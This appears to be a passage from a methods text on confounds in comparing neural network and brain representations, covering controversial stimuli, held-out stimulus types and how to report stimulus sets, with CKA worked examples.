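If the candidate models are known in advance, an experimenter can choose stimuli for which the models' predictions differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced such *controversial stimuli* for image networks in 2020, and Dujmović and colleagues recommend them for testing RSA results. In the 20-picture set, only the small animal and the large vehicle distinguish a response to category from a response to size. Adding more of both until the set is balanced lowers the size-only model's CKA with R from 0.76 to 0.24. A set of mostly small animals and large vehicles would confound category with size again, in the opposite direction, and the CKA would rise.

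Stimuli designed to separate a particular set of models may need to be replaced when a new model is added. They may also be unusual images, so a model's score on them doesn't estimate how well it matches the brain on ordinary images.

Another remedy is to test a fitted map on a whole held-out type of stimulus, such as a background, a pose or an object category, rather than on a random share of the images. This can break correlations in the stimulus set, as the background swap did, whereas a random split preserves them. It exposes only confounds that differ between the types, so a texture that always accompanies a shape would go undetected. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical correction that fully removes unknown confounds from natural images. They advise using several varied data sets and experiments that change one property at a time.

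Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every category compared, because no summary of the set, such as its size or spread, predicted its effect. They also recommend reporting the rule for excluding stimuli and testing other versions of it. In Polish, the frequency features led the speech models by 0.047, but discarding vowels shorter than a chosen cutoff could shrink that lead to 0.002. In the worked example, the CKA of 0.76 between R and the size-only model is much less misleading if the researcher adds that 18 of the 20 pictures were large animals or small vehicles.
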